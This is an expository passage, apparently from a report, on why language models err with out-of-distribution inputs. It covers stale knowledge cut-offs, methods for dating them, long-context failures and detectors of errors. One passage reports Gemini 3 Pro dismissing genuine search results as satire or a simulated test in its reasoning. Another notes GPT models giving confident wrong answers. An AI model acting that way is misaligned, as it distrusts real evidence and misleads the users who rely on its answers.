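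A likely explanation is that any training document set after data collection ended must be a forecast, fiction or a mistake. For a model whose data ended in 2024, this was true of every text set in November 2025. The model could have learned this as a rule because the training data contained no exceptions. In deployment, almost every dated prompt breaks the rule. This is distribution shift in the strict sense, although the date may be the only unfamiliar part of the request.

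It would also explain why Karpathy's articles did not change the model's answer. Someone staging a test or writing a story set in 2025 would also supply articles from 2025, so the articles fit a real date and an invented one about equally well. Results from the model's own search tool should be stronger evidence, since a user can't easily forge them. They changed the model's answer in Karpathy's case, but search results don't always do so.

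*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, gives several examples of Gemini 3 Pro doubting its search results. When the user asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had called the search results "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it. The user says that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time and tokens on these theories, so the answers alone would rarely reveal the problem.

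These are individual reports, mostly about one family of models, and they don't show how often denial happens. Google can also correct such behaviour quickly in a product. In May 2025, its AI answers in web search denied that the year was 2025, and Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) reported that the error was fixed by 30 May.

### Stated cut-offs and the gap at release

Even on the day of its release, a model's knowledge is months old. The table counts the gap from the end of the stated month:

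| Model | Stated cut-off | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, some domains | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, other domains | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 19 months |

The cut-offs come from the developers' pages: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Astra's release date comes from LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, and Gemini's is the date of its entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

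The gap then grows by a month for every month the model stays in use, and a new version does not necessarily reduce it. Anthropic later added Claude Fable 5.2 with the same cut-off as Fable 5.1, June 2026. Models on sale at the same time can also have different cut-offs. When Fable 5.1 was new, Anthropic also listed Claude Sonnet 5, which had a cut-off of January 2026, so customers who chose that cheaper model got knowledge five months older.

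Gemini 3.8 Flash has two rows because Google warns that the model's knowledge of some domains, which it does not name, may stop at January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* includes the same warning, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives only a cut-off date of March 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash's knowledge may have been just as uneven, in which case the single date was misleading.

### Why knowledge fades before the stated date

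One reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. News reports come first, followed by analyses, encyclopaedia entries, court records and passing mentions in texts on other subjects. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of everything people will ever write about an event appears within six months, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. The share available after m months is then

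1 − 0.5^(m/6)

That share is 11% for an event that happened one month before data collection ended, 29% at three months, 75% at a year and 94% at two years. The training data would contain far less about an election held one month before the cut-off than about one held two years before it.

Anthropic recognises this problem by publishing two dates for each model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a marketing blog's compilation, describes the first as the end of the training data and the second as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. It lists August 2025 and May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* confirms the August date. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026, so there is no final stretch of thinner knowledge. Anthropic may have added extra recent material, but outsiders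 can't tell from the dates.

Old copies of web pages add more outdated text to the training data. Other sites copy Wikipedia articles and may never update them, so a web crawl from 2023 can contain an article as it stood in 2016. As with outdated library functions, copies of the older version may outnumber copies of the newer one, and the model then learns the older version better.

Developers can also add newer material after the main crawl. OpenAI gives Astra a cut-off of 30 April 2026, although some of its data came in as late as 6 August. Astra may therefore have learned about a few events in July but not most events in June. If the additions cover programming but not labour law, for example, a user can't infer from a correct answer about a new software release whether the model has seen the latest safety limits.

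### Finding the best-predicted version of a document

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cut-off" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. The paper estimates this date by comparing how well a model predicts different versions of the same text.

They began with about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then gave the first 512 tokens of each version to a model and measured its perplexity, a number that is lower when the model predicts the text better. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next,

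perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the averages so that a model's best month is 0 and its worst is 1:

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

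The month with a value of 0 is the effective cut-off. The rescaling lets readers compare the shapes of different models' curves, but it hides how large the differences between months are. Averages of 10, 10.2 and 10.4 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do averages of 10, 15 and 20. The curve can also have a broad bottom, so Cheng and colleagues advise readers to treat the result as a range of dates.

Three models trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text, had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia articles from around March 2020. This matches the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy, which was repeated three times in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

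To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data of several open models, nearly four trillion tokens. They used the opening of each Wikipedia article as a query, kept close matches among the top ten results and dated each match by the monthly version of the article it most resembled. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Together, these old versions outweighed the one recent copy, although not every old version contains an outdated fact.

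Developers try to remove repeated documents, a step called deduplication, but their software missed many of these copies, including some that differed only in spaces or citation numbers. Another data set, RefinedWeb, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site. A model trained only on RefinedWeb still best predicted Wikipedia text from around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

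Deduplication can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately included repeated copies of Wikipedia. When developers removed the repeats and trained a new version of Pythia, its effective cut-off moved to an earlier date because old Wikipedia copies from the web had more influence.

The models were tested on the same articles but had different best months, which matched the versions that were common in their training data. Differences in how hard each month's articles were to predict can't explain this. The results for news are less secure. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020, and it rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. But each month had different articles, and early 2020 was also the start of the pandemic, so the articles themselves may have been harder to predict. Testing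 models with later training data would have shown whether they were, but Cheng and colleagues had no articles recent enough to do this.

The method needs the probability of every token, which companies often don't provide for closed models. Researchers also can't verify the answer unless they can inspect the training data. Marc Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also applied the method to some closed models but could not check those results.

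### Finding the date when correct answers stop

LLMLagBench, the benchmark behind the lead example, uses only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a model to turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. They dropped questions that a model could answer without having read the news, such as when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021.

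The prompt instructs the model to give a short answer, or to write "I don't know" if it does not know. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the correct one. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions.

The benchmark then puts the scores in date order and looks for sudden changes in their average, using an algorithm called PELT. More changes always make it possible to fit the scores more closely, so the algorithm charges a penalty, β, for each one. A common version of the calculation minimises

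sum of (score − average of its period)² + β × number of changes

For example, six questions might have scores of 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. With no change, the average is 1 and the total is 6. With a change after the third question, each period's average matches its scores exactly, so the total is β. If β is 3, the algorithm accepts that change. It rejects a second one, which would raise the total to 6 without improving the fit.

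These are some of the results:

| Model | Stated cut-off | Detected changes | Average score before first change | Refusals after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 1.46 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
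| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

For the first three models, the stated date is close to a detected change. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy fell ten months before the stated date. OpenAI's date could still be right, because the model scored only 0.72 out of 2 even on older events. It could have been trained on a modest amount of text from 2024 without learning enough to raise its score.

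The two Gemma models show the same difficulty, since Google gives them the same cut-off but LLMLagBench detects a date four months earlier for the smaller one. In *Dated Data*, by contrast, small and large versions of Pythia all had the same best month. Even when a small model can't recall the facts in a familiar text, it can still predict that text better than an unfamiliar one. The date LLMLagBench detects therefore depends on both how recent the training data are and how much the model remembers. For a user who wants a correct answer, that date may be more useful than the date of the data itself.

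The early changes are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two changes were trained in separate phases, first on a main body of data up to early 2023 and then on selective updates. But at least eleven models from nine companies have their first change in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine companies finished a main phase of training then. They may have shared a source that ended around that time, or the questions may have become harder. Harder questions would not fully explain the changes, because GPT-4o and the Grok models show no drop on that date. Until someone separates these possibilities, the February 2023 dates are weak evidence about any one model's training.

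Refusals complicate the estimates too, because a model post-trained to decline questions about events after a certain date will score lower on them even if it has learned about some of those events. The benchmark therefore reports refusals separately. Refusal rates also indicate how a model is likely to fail. GPT-4o declined 99% of questions after its last change, whereas Gemma 3 4B declined 13%, so it tried to answer most questions about events it had probably never read about. Refusals may well be rarer in ordinary conversation, since the benchmark's prompt invites "I don't know".

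Asking a model for its cut-off can't replace these tests, because the model can give the wrong date. Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Earlier models' cut-offs appear on many web pages, so a new model may be repeating one of those dates.

### When a model does not search

Web search can supply information missing from the training data, but only if the model or the software around it runs a search. The need is obvious when a user asks for today's headlines. It is less obvious with the question about lead in workers' blood, which contains no date or word such as "latest" and reads like a question from a medical textbook. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognise such questions as time-sensitive.

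The difficulty is partly circular. A model that knew the limit had changed would not need to search for it. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is estimate how likely a fact of this kind is to have changed. If r is the chance of a change in any one year and t is the number of years since the model's data ended, that probability is

1 − (1 − r)^t

Suppose a workplace safety limit has a 5% chance of changing each year and the holder of a political office has a 20% chance. After 18 months, the probabilities that they have changed are about 7% and 28%. A model that searches only when this probability exceeds 10% would look up the office-holder but answer a question about the limit from memory. If a medical recommendation relies on the limit, a 7% risk of using the wrong one is high enough to justify a search, so the threshold should depend on the harm an error could cause.

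The formula also shows why a model needs the current date even when nobody asks for it. If the model works as if no time has passed, t is zero, and so is the probability that any fact has changed. There is then no reason to search for anything the model learned in training. Putting the date in the input can correct this if the model treats that date as correct.

A model that decides to search can still fail to give the current answer. It may put an old year in its query, get incomplete or outdated pages, or find the right page and dismiss it, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did in its reasoning. Suppose that a model searches for 40% of questions like the one about lead, finds the right page in 90% of those searches and uses it correctly in 95% of those cases. It then gets the current answer through search 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 34% of the time. A perfect search engine would raise that only to 38%,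 whereas always searching would raise it to 86%.

LLMLagBench tests models without search, so its scores do not predict how well a product with search would answer. They also can't show whether a product would search when it needs to, because the questions are clearly about news events and many include a date. A better test of search would use facts that changed after the cut-off and ask about each one with and without the words "as of today". If a model searched when those words were present but answered from memory when they were absent, the missing time cue would explain the difference, since both versions need the same unseen fact. Users can supply that cue themselves by stating the date and the country and asking for the rule now in force.

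## Errors as the input approaches the context-window limit

A language model given a long contract or an afternoon's chat may ignore an instruction from the first page, miss a date that is in the text, confuse two similar clauses or start repeating itself. In one example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a long chat history and asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. It answered that the history did not give the dates, but both were there.

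Models also invent more answers when the input is longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, first with 32,000 tokens of text and then with 128,000. The median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no decline. Most models made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

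Inputs near the context-window limit are plausibly out of distribution, since most web pages are far shorter than a modern context window. But some errors on these inputs happen because part of the text never reached the model.

### Text that never reaches the model

The context window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the answer. When they don't fit, the software around the model may silently drop the oldest messages, cut the middle of the input or replace earlier text with a summary.

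*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with inputs of up to a million tokens, cuts the middle out of any input that exceeds a model's window. A model with a 400,000-token window therefore loses 60% of a million-token input, and a fact placed at random has only a 40% chance of reaching it. A customer can still use the score to judge how the model copes with a million tokens, but can't tell from it whether the model overlooked the fact or never received it.

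Summaries lose details more gradually. If each summary keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, five in a row keep about 59% (0.9⁵). OpenAI acknowledges that its version, called compaction, can leave out why an earlier fix failed, and an agent without that information might try it again. For GPT-6 Astra, the company added an experimental option to its coding tool, Codex, that keeps notes and lets the model search earlier context windows.

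### How a position can be unfamiliar

Even when the model receives all the text, it may not have learned to handle tokens so far apart. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to work out which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. It represents each token as a list of numbers and compares the lists. The comparison alone doesn't reflect word order, so the model needs a way to encode each token's position.

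Many models use rotary position encoding. It splits a list of, say, 128 numbers into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns that point by a fixed angle for every token of position. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) gives the usual formula for the angle, in radians:

θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the list, i numbers the pairs from 0, and 10,000 is the default base. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles affects the result. *PoSE* (2023) explains that the encoding therefore records how far apart the tokens are rather than their positions in the text.

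The first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens. The last pair, with i = 63, turns by 10000^(−126/128), or about 0.000115 radians, per token, so it needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn. In training on texts of 4,096 tokens, the first pair completes more than 650 turns, but the last covers only 7.5% of one. Eighteen of the 64 pairs never complete a turn within that length.

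If this model receives 8,000 tokens, the slowest pair reaches 53 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. The input is therefore out of distribution even if every sentence in it is ordinary. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) warns that such positions can produce attention scores high enough to ruin the attention mechanism.

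Their solution, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To extend a window from length L to a longer length L′, it replaces position m with

m × L / L′

When a developer extends a window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the formula divides every position by eight. Token 32,000 gets position 4,000, and the slowest pair stays within the 27 degrees it covered in training. But neighbouring tokens are now only an eighth of a position apart, a spacing that is also new to the model. Chen and colleagues corrected this with up to 1,000 steps of further training. *YaRN* (2023) puts that training at a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude less than pre-training.

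YaRN, a later method, treats fast and slow pairs differently. Chroma used it to extend the windows of the Qwen models it tested from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. An advertised window can therefore be several times longer than the texts used for most of the model's training.

### Long distances are rare even inside the window

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, point out that training includes few examples of tokens that are far apart, even when every text fills the context window. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs of tokens are one step apart, but only one pair is 2,047 steps apart, and about 6% of pairs are at least 1,536 steps apart. Real texts are often shorter, and in SlimPajama, a public training corpus, that share was below 5%.

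In one study, researchers trained two models from scratch on SlimPajama, with context windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length. A model's effective context length was the length of the longest text in which it could still find at least two of the numbers.

The model with the larger window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens. The other needed about a trillion, although 1,400 tokens fit easily into both windows. The difference disappeared when An and colleagues counted how often a given distance between tokens had occurred in each model's training. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times. As in the wheat-field example, only the training changed, so having fewer training examples at long distances must have caused the difference.

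They also found a way to avoid rare distances without any retraining. In a nine-token text, the last token sees the others, and itself, at these distances:

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

Their method, STRING, drops the three longest distances and reuses shorter ones:

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

It then adds a small number to the first six so that the model can still recognise its nearest neighbours. This raised scores on the hidden-number test by an average of 18 points across seven open models. Since the text and the model's weights stayed the same, rare distances probably caused many of the original errors.

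Most open models at the time had an effective length of less than half their training length. Llama 3.1 70B, with a window of 128,000 tokens, had an effective length of 64,000 on the RULER benchmark. Developers may have trained newer models on many more long texts, but outsiders usually can't check this.

### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma's July 2025 study tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The company sells retrieval software, so it benefits commercially if models are unreliable on long inputs, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

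In the main experiment, Chroma hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence recommended writing every week. Chroma kept the question and the sentence the same and tested them with eight increasingly long versions of the surrounding text.

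Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Most of the better models could answer even those questions in short texts, so the questions themselves were not too hard. Adding one distractor, such as advice from a college professor when the question asked about a classmate's advice, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. When distractors were present, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models were more likely to reply that they could not find an answer.

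The models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma has no explanation for this, and it is hard to explain by unfamiliarity, because shuffled essays look much less like training data than real ones do.

In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. They did much better when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Reasoning before answering improved both scores but did not eliminate the difference. With the full history, the models must also find the relevant messages, so the task is harder as well as longer.

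In the last test, the models had to copy a text of one word, such as "apple", repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell steadily as the text got longer. Gemini models began to insert words that were not in the text at around 500 to 750 words, and Qwen3-8B, at 5,000 words, wrote that it needed a break and some fresh air. The output in this test grows with the input, so a longer text gives a model more chances to make a mistake that disrupts the rest of the copy. Text that repeats one word is also unusual at any length, so the errors may not be due to length alone.

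There is no single bad position in the input that users can avoid. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input. Position mattered less in Chroma's tests, where trying 11 positions for the hidden sentence made no notable difference, though in the copying test models placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. An and colleagues found most failures in the first third of the text, farthest from the question.

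The difficulty was only partly constant, contrary to Chroma's claim. Chroma deliberately chose hidden sentences on themes that were common in the surrounding text, such as advice on writing, so a longer text contained more passages that resembled the answer but did not answer the question.

### Longer inputs with the evidence easy to find

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the need to search the input for relevant information. They put all the information needed for a task at the start, followed by filler and then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without an error. Its accuracy in answering them was still 24% lower than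 with short inputs.

The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then hid the filler from the attention mechanism while leaving the position numbers unchanged. Llama now had the same visible text as in the short version, but with a gap of 30,000 positions in the middle. It lost 21 points on MMLU and 50 points on a task that involved adding three numbers.

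Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives good reason to doubt that unfamiliar distances cause errors. Liu placed sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in neutral filler and asked a small Qwen model for the code. In inputs of 32,000 tokens, the model was right 96–99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48–54% of the time when the same filler was hidden from it. The distance to the sentence was the same in both cases, so distance alone can't have caused the errors. They probably came from the huge empty gap left by hiding the filler, since no training text contains such a gap.

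Blank spaces also reduced accuracy more than neutral text did. The same model scored 59.1% on MMLU questions with no filler. When the questions were extended to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with spaces. Long runs of spaces are presumably rare in training data, so two of the three fillers that Du and colleagues used may have tested the effect of unusual input more than the effect of length.

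Liu's result doesn't rule out that a long input impairs reasoning even when it doesn't impair search, because the models were small and Liu did not test neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Du and colleagues also found losses of up to 20% when the input began with 30,000 spaces and the information came directly before the question, which again suggests that the distance between them is not the cause.

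The larger commercial models in the study lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 4, and both still added the numbers perfectly. The paper reports a 68-point loss for Claude, but it gives identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks. At least one of those rows is probably a copying error, so the Claude results need checking.

### Competition for attention

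A competing explanation is that other text draws attention away from the evidence. Attention is a set of shares that add up to 100%. If the evidence has a score of s, and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its share is

eˢ / (eˢ + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

The scores in this example are invented. The evidence is a single token with a score of 10, irrelevant tokens score 0, and near-copies of the evidence score 9.5:

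| Other tokens in the input | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 irrelevant | 96% |
| 32,000 irrelevant | 41% |
| 1,000 irrelevant and 1 near-copy | 61% |
| 1,000 irrelevant and 10 near-copies | 14% |

Irrelevant text can dilute attention, but it takes a great deal of it. One near-copy takes as much as about 13,400 irrelevant tokens.

Liu measured shares of attention in five open models over 126,473 trials. The share on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in how badly the models did, compared with 2–8% for input length. This is only a correlation, because Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether accuracy changed too.

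Liu's most dramatic figures also overstate the effect of competing statements. When the filler consisted of similar statements about other secret codes, accuracy fell to 11–21% in inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But the program that generated these statements chose from only 51 nouns, so the longer inputs contained several different codes for the river, about 50 of them at 32,000 tokens. Nothing in the text showed which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that contained no contradiction, accuracy was 97–100%.

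*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found a similar threshold. Distractors with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. But accuracy fell to 67% when one of 50 distractors was highly similar to the target, and to 33% when two were.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) provide a fairer test in *The First Drop of Ink*, because their questions always had one right answer. They kept the input at a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of misleading passages, which came from Wikipedia and were on the same topic but did not contain the answer. Raising that share from zero to 10% caused most of the drop in performance. For one Qwen model, it accounted for 58% of the total drop on one set of questions.

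This pattern follows from the attention formula. In the table above, the first near-copy takes 35 points of attention from the evidence, whereas the next nine take about 5 points each. Removing half of the misleading passages should therefore help very little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly because it shortened the input, and that removing misleading passages made a large difference in itself only when almost none remained.

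### Longer tasks are usually harder

In ordinary use, a longer input usually gives the model more work to do, so errors that seem to come from length may come from difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at about 128,000 tokens while making them harder. Several of the models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions, but scores collapsed as the difficulty rose.

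For agents too, the number of steps seems to matter more than context length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents whose context grew naturally with agents whose context the researchers padded or compressed. Each doubling of the number of dependent steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with natural context and 0.67 with padding, and by 0.50 with compression. Padding lowered success overall but did not speed up the decline, as the difference between 0.64 and 0.67 was not statistically significant. After one doubling, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would fall to 72% with natural context and 67% with compressed context.

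*ProgramDistill* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with nine models that repaired web applications. The models succeeded less often on tasks with more dependent repairs, even when context lengths were similar. An agent's own code can add to the difficulty because it tends to grow more complex with each round of edits.

*FronTalk* (2026) distinguishes two problems that users of coding chats may confuse. Most models forgot earlier requirements as the conversation went on, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which otherwise coped well with more than 100,000 tokens. Other models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, also performed worse overall. Limiting Claude's context to 10,000 tokens improved its results, whereas compression made the agents' results worse. Whether cutting text helps probably depends on whether later steps need it.

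Input length had a much smaller effect in a test where the longer input added little work. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles, increasing the input from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Because the shortest input was about 99,000 tokens, the test could not have detected a decline below that length.

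Long inputs can also change how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of unrelated text before a problem shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions shortened it by 50%. Accuracy fell on medium and hard problems, but only slightly on easy ones. Such inputs would be out of distribution for post-training if the problems used to train reasoning rarely follow pages of other text, but the experiment doesn't test this. *CL-bench* (2026) found that more reasoning effort helped many models on long contexts but often made little difference on short ones.

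### Results for recent models

OpenAI reports results on MRCR, a test built from long conversations that contain several nearly identical requests. The model must find a particular one, such as the third, and reproduce the response to it. In these results there are eight such requests:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

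If these figures from OpenAI are right, competition between similar passages does not have to be a limit, because MRCR contains many such passages. But the test has been public since 2025, and the company may have trained Astra on similar tasks. That training would have made the task familiar, which would fit the unfamiliarity explanation, but the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of long input. Cheaper models can be much weaker. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives scores of 41.3% for Luna, a budget model, and 91.5% for Sol.

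Huang and colleagues independently compared 26 models, not including Astra. They averaged each model's scores over input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and again over lengths up to a million tokens. The second average was 24% lower for the typical model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning had the largest, 60.5%.

The decline depended heavily on the task. On a version of MRCR, GPT-5.2 averaged 88 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 47 on inputs of up to a million. The second average includes the shorter inputs, so the model must have scored only about 42 on those between 128,000 and a million tokens. On a task that involved classifying a new item after reading many labelled examples, its average was still 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly scored 50 on MRCR and 98 on classification.

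If unfamiliar positions alone caused the errors, scores should have fallen on both tasks. The difference more likely arises because a model can miss many of the labelled examples and still learn the categories, but fails MRCR if it misses the one relevant message. Truncation would produce the same pattern, however, because cutting the middle of the input may remove that message but still leaves plenty of examples. For any model whose window is shorter than a million tokens, the scores don't show whether the model overlooked the message or truncation removed it.

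### What an early decline implies

If the only problem were positions beyond the trained range, a model would work normally within that range and fail beyond it. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, whose F1 score dropped from 0.56 to 0.30 between 40% and 50% of its maximum length. The study presents its use of natural-length texts, without padding or cutting, as a strength. However, the long texts came with different questions from the short ones, and those questions may have been harder.

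Distances that were rare in training would cause an earlier and more gradual decline, which fits the open models of 2024. They can't explain errors that begin after a few hundred tokens, as in the copying test or the shortened reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, because such short distances are among the most common in training. When a model with a million-token window fails at 20,000 tokens, it makes more sense to look first for contradictory statements, similar passages, missing text or a task with many steps.

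Near the limit, unfamiliar length becomes a more plausible cause of errors, but the other causes also grow stronger. The advertised window specifies only how much text fits. A model's effective context length varies by task, so a perfect MRCR score at 500,000 tokens doesn't guarantee that the model can reconcile the clauses of a 50,000-token contract.

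## Detection from the model's probabilities, repeated answers and internal activity

An invented birthday, an outdated safety limit and a fictional package all read like correct answers. Software can look for warning signs that a reader can't see by checking the probabilities the model assigned to its words, disagreement between repeated answers, and activity inside the model. Most of these detectors look for errors, whatever their cause, so a warning is only indirect evidence that a request was out of distribution.

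Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure what share of warnings will be right, since that also depends on how common errors are.

### Probability and perplexity

Perplexity, which also helped to date models' knowledge of Wikipedia, measures how well a model predicts the tokens in a text on average. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A detector can compute the perplexity of the user's input to estimate how familiar the input is to the model, or that of the answer to estimate how reliable the answer is.

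Low perplexity doesn't prove that an input was familiar. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a strange text can become predictable as it goes on. After 500 repetitions of "apple", another "apple" is easy to predict, although very few training documents look like that. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so one unfamiliar function name among hundreds of ordinary tokens may barely raise it.

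The same averaging can hide a guessed detail in an answer. Suppose a ten-token answer gives someone's birthday. Nine tokens are stock wording with a probability of 0.99 each, and the date, treated here as one token, is a random guess with a probability of 1/365. The perplexity is about 1.8. A correct answer in less common wording, with a probability of 0.5 for every token, has a perplexity of 2 and so looks riskier. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) criticises perplexity for reducing an answer to one average. Some detectors instead use the least certain stretch of the answer. That would catch the random date, but would miss a false date to which the model gave a probability of 90%.

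Companies often withhold these probabilities, likely in part because competitors could use them to help train a copy of the model. As a result, in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) could test GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 only through repeated answers and stated confidence. Outsiders can estimate the probabilities by asking for many answers and counting the results, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, but this takes many requests and works badly for rare tokens.

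### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership test uses a model's probabilities to predict whether the model was trained on a particular text. The simplest kind computes the text's perplexity and classifies the text as training data if the perplexity is below a threshold. These tests perform poorly on models trained on very large corpora.

The main reason is that most documents appear only once or a few times among trillions of training tokens, so each one changes the model's predictions very little. Suppose that training on an article lowers its perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, while the perplexity of ordinary articles ranges from 5 to 40. A plain news report that was not in the training data will then often have a lower perplexity than a difficult essay that was. Texts that occur many times in the training data are easier to detect, but users are seldom unsure about them.

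It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. RefinedWeb has no pages from Wikipedia itself, but it has copies of Wikipedia articles. If a test reports that a model trained on RefinedWeb saw the Wikipedia page for one of those articles, the result is wrong, even though most of the page's text was in the training data.

Some tests of whether a text was in a model's training data look more accurate than they are because of how researchers chose the examples. If the known training texts all predate the cut-off and the others all come after it, a test can succeed by detecting new names and topics. Even a perfect test would not show whether the model can answer a question, because a model may have trained on a page that gives someone's birthday without learning the date.

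### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

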